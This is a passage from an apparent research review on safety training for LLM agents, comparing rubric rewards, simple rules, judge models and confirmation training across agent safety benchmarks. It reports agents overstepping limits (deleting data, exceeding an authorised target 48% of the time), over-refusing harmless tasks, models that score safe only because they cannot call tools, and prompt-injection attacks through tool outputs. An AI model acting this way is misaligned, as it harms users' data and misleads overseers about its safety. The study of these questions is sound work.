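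*RUBAS* also led on a test of tool-related hallucination, such as claiming to have used a tool that doesn't exist. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 33.6 to 61.6 after training with the rubric, and to 53.5 after training with simple rules.

### How much did the rubric add?

On Qwen3-8B, *RUBAS* lowered average risk by 36.8 points, and simple rules lowered it by 28.5, about three-quarters as much. On Qwen3-14B, simple rules achieved 95% of the reduction from *RUBAS*. The results for each benchmark, which show where the rubric helped, are risk scores before training, with simple rules, and with *RUBAS*. GLM-4.7-Flash has no score with simple rules because the rules broke the model.

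| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 61.1 / 29.4 / 16.3 | 59.3 / 26.1 / 21.0 | 54.7 / – / 40.4 |
| InjecAgent | 5.5 / 2.3 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.4 / – / 0.0 |
| AgentHarm | 52.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 57.8 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 23.6 / – / 2.5 |
| Agent Security Bench | 91.3 / 65.0 / 47.3 | 99.0 / 77.8 / 78.0 | 69.5 / – / 69.8 |

Simple rules already brought the risk from openly harmful requests to 1% or less on both Qwen models, so a detailed rubric wasn't needed for them. Attacks in the user's prompt still succeeded about half the time against the best model, and training made no difference to GLM-4.7-Flash.

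The small gap on Qwen3-14B is less surprising given how much the two rewards overlap. On most harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the training data, both the instructions for writing *RUBAS* rubrics and the simple rules forbid tool calls and require a refusal. The rewards differ more on sensitive and benign tasks, and on harmful tasks where the danger appears only after the first tool call.

The same imbalance may help explain why the rules broke GLM-4.7-Flash. An agent that refuses everything and never calls a tool earns full reward on 85% of the tasks. *RUBAS* had this problem too, but its graded scores probably gave GRPO more differences between rollouts to learn from. The researchers suggest another reason, that models with many specialised parts, such as GLM-4.7-Flash, are more sensitive to the choice of reward.

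Two of the alternatives were also at a disadvantage. The guard model read only the final reply, so it couldn't penalise an agent that deleted files and then described the job politely. The DPO pairs came from Qwen3-8B even when a different model was being trained, which might partly explain why DPO broke the other two models but not Qwen3-8B. A stronger comparison would have one capable grader read the whole run and give a single overall mark. Without it, the experiment can't separate the benefit of a checklist from the benefit of looking at the tool calls.

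### What happens when a dimension is missing

The researchers also retrained with one of the rubric's four dimensions removed each time. They report a safety score, which is 100 minus average risk. The full version's scores match those of Qwen3-8B:

| Dimension removed | Safety score | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Final response | 72.1 (−12.0) | Almost unchanged |
| Tool choice | 78.4 (−5.7) | Almost unchanged |
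| Arguments | 90.3 (+6.2) | 75.7 (−3.8) |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 (−2.1) |

When the researchers removed the final-response dimension, average risk was 27.9%, higher than with simple rules. This dimension contains the refusal item, the only item that a model judges. That item may matter a great deal, but its separate effect is unknown because removing the dimension also removed the limits on the reply's text and length.

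More surprisingly, measured safety rose when the items on arguments were removed, even though items that stop an agent from passing on passwords or spending too much should make it safer. The full version already showed almost zero risk on InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the other two benchmarks, whose combined risk would have had to fall from about 64 points to 39 or less.

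The drop in tool-use accuracy may explain the apparent gain in safety. If an agent calls tools less often or gets the arguments wrong, some attacks will fail for that reason alone, and a benchmark that counts successful attacks will score the agent as safer. The researchers caution that the model may only appear safer.

The broken models support this reading. After DPO, GLM-4.7-Flash could no longer call tools at all, yet it had the lowest average risk in the experiment, 6.9%. It scored a perfect 0.0 on three of the four safety benchmarks, so a model can do well on those three even if it can't do useful work such as tidying a folder. Its risk score on Agent-SafetyBench was 27.7, which suggests that this benchmark is probably the most informative of the four.

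BFCL tests whether agents can call tools, but its tasks are harmless, so it can't show whether an agent refuses legitimate requests that carry some risk. The experiment doesn't measure this separately. The office assistant's task is a legitimate but risky request, and only 10% of the training data was like it.

### How far the results carry

*RUBAS* is better evidence for a detailed, task-specific reward than for model grading. Because programs checked every item except refusal, the results don't show what would happen with a grader that makes mistakes or accepts reassuring remarks. The experiment also doesn't test step-level rewards, because the reward went to the whole run.

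Overlap between training and testing could also inflate the improvement over the untrained model. Of the 805 tool names in the training environments, 565 came from Agent-SafetyBench and 112 from InjecAgent. The researchers wrote new descriptions and code for the tools and used none of the test prompts, but a trained agent would still see many familiar names in the tests. The overlap probably has less effect on the lead over the version trained with simple rules, because that version trained in the same environments.

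Neither AgentHarm nor Agent Security Bench supplied any tool names. On AgentHarm, the rubric and the rules were within one point of each other for both Qwen models. On Agent Security Bench, the rubric led by 17.7 points for Qwen3-8B and trailed by 0.2 for Qwen3-14B. So on tests without the overlap, the rubric clearly beat simple rules on only one benchmark, with one model. The researchers repeated training with other random seeds only when a model broke down, so the 1.6-point lead in average risk for Qwen3-14B could easily be chance.

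The runs were also short, at four rounds of output. An agent can delete the wrong file in that time, but there is little room for small risks to accumulate or for the agent to act on approval the user gave twenty steps earlier. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers say the method still needs testing with live tools and real users' instructions.

### Training an agent to ask first

The simple rules in *RUBAS* left out the confirmation step, the part of Sha and colleagues' design that matters most for the office assistant. In the original, an agent must carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask for confirmation before a sensitive action. During training, a simulated user answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns the reward only if it asks and then obeys the answer.

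In one of their examples, a system administrator tells the trained agent to remove temporary files from a named folder, and it asks for approval before deleting them. The table shows results for the version that also learned to handle malicious tool outputs:

| Test | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Own malicious requests (higher is safer) | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
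| Own sensitive requests (higher is safer) | 0 → 97.3 | 0 → 86.2 |
| Public benchmark of risky requests (higher is safer) | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 3.0 |
| Own harmless tasks | 56.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 94.6 |
| BFCL | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

The agents did almost perfectly on tests that resembled their training and much worse on public tests. The untrained model's scores of zero on sensitive requests may also exaggerate the change, because a request for confirmation had to use a special tag to count, and that model had not been trained to use it.

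The larger model lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, which is hard to reconcile with Sha and colleagues' conclusion that their training preserves usefulness. They base that conclusion partly on their own harmless tasks, where scores rose.

Training against one threat also made another worse. When the larger model was trained only on risky user requests, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 51.4% of the time on InjecAgent, up from 12.4% before training. Adding malicious tools to training fixed this, but the model's score on the public benchmark of risky requests then fell from 88.8 to 43.5. A rubric that covers only user requests could have similar side effects.

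### When a model judges the whole run

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, come closer to testing a model's judgement. For each task, the policy produces four runs, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A run's safety reward is its number of wins, from 0 to 3, with half a point for a tie. The judge works from a short prompt, because Agarwal and colleagues consider hand-written rubrics brittle. They trained on Agent-SafetyBench and tested on other benchmarks:

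| Measure (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmless AgentHarm tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Successful attacks in the user's prompt | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Successful attacks in tool outputs | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |

Training made Phi-4 less safe. The model had initially refused many harmless requests, and it became more willing to act on both harmless and harmful ones. A judge that rewards both safety and usefulness moves each model towards the balance it scores highest, so a very cautious model can become more dangerous.

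The training also reduced privacy leaks, the other risk in the office task. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak private information while using tools, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 32% to 26% and its helpfulness rose slightly. Phi-4 also leaked less but became less helpful.

Replacing the comparisons with a separate mark for each run made Qwen2.5-7B less safe. Its harm score was 0.14 instead of 0.09, and attacks in tool outputs succeeded 44% of the time, more often than before training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single mark doesn't show when the agent went wrong. An agent that refuses at once and one that follows a planted instruction before stopping may get similar marks, but a judge that sees both runs can tell which is safer. They didn't test a rubric with an item for this distinction, which might have reduced the difference in safety. Comparing every pair also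 takes much more computation for larger groups, since four runs require six comparisons and eight require 28.

Some of the safety in this method can come from giving the agent a refusal tool and instructions to check risky actions before taking them. With these additions and no training, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but it began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks.

### Rewarding safety without losing usefulness

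In *RUBAS*, removing the helpfulness dimension lowered tool-use accuracy by about two points. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) found a larger decline when they rewarded safety alone. Their method collects the agent's failed runs and has the same model propose corrections. Benchmark checks then score each correction on security, usefulness, needless refusal and whether the run is valid. A correction must reach a minimum on the last three, and the method discards it if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The model first imitates the remaining corrections and then trains with a variant of GRPO.

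Two rounds of training reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo from 81.2% to 54.0% and raised the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task despite the attack from 13.2% to 39.2%. A version whose GRPO stage rewarded only safety had almost the same attack success rate, 55.2%, but completed only 28.6% of the tasks. This supports making helpfulness a separate part of the reward, as *RUBAS* does. Yin and colleagues trained and tested on different tasks from the same benchmarks, so these gains may not carry over to other settings.

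### Does later training undo the gains?

Developers often continue to train an agent after teaching it safety. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. They first trained it to imitate runs that completed tasks, avoided hazards or refused harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and the share of attacks the agent avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

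*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. An evaluator model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, and the researchers trained agents with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The agents kept 84% of their safety gains after the helpfulness training. Neither study taught safety through online reinforcement learning on a rubric, so safety gains from that method might be more or less durable.

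### What OpenAI reports about its own agents

At least one large developer has rewarded a specific safe action during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. OpenAI had noticed that its coding agents were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's edits, so during training it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. This is in effect a one-item rubric, which code could check by comparing the files. OpenAI also prompted the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits, which makes the effect of the reward harder to isolate in everyday use.

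A later model did worse on destructive actions in general. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) cites OpenAI's internal simulations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively 0.019% of the time, about six times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.003%. According to OpenAI, the newer model tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it. A rubric item that protects users' edits wouldn't necessarily correct that tendency.

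The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026. OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic tests. OpenAI also gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. However, these tests compare whole models, which may differ in far more than their safety rewards.
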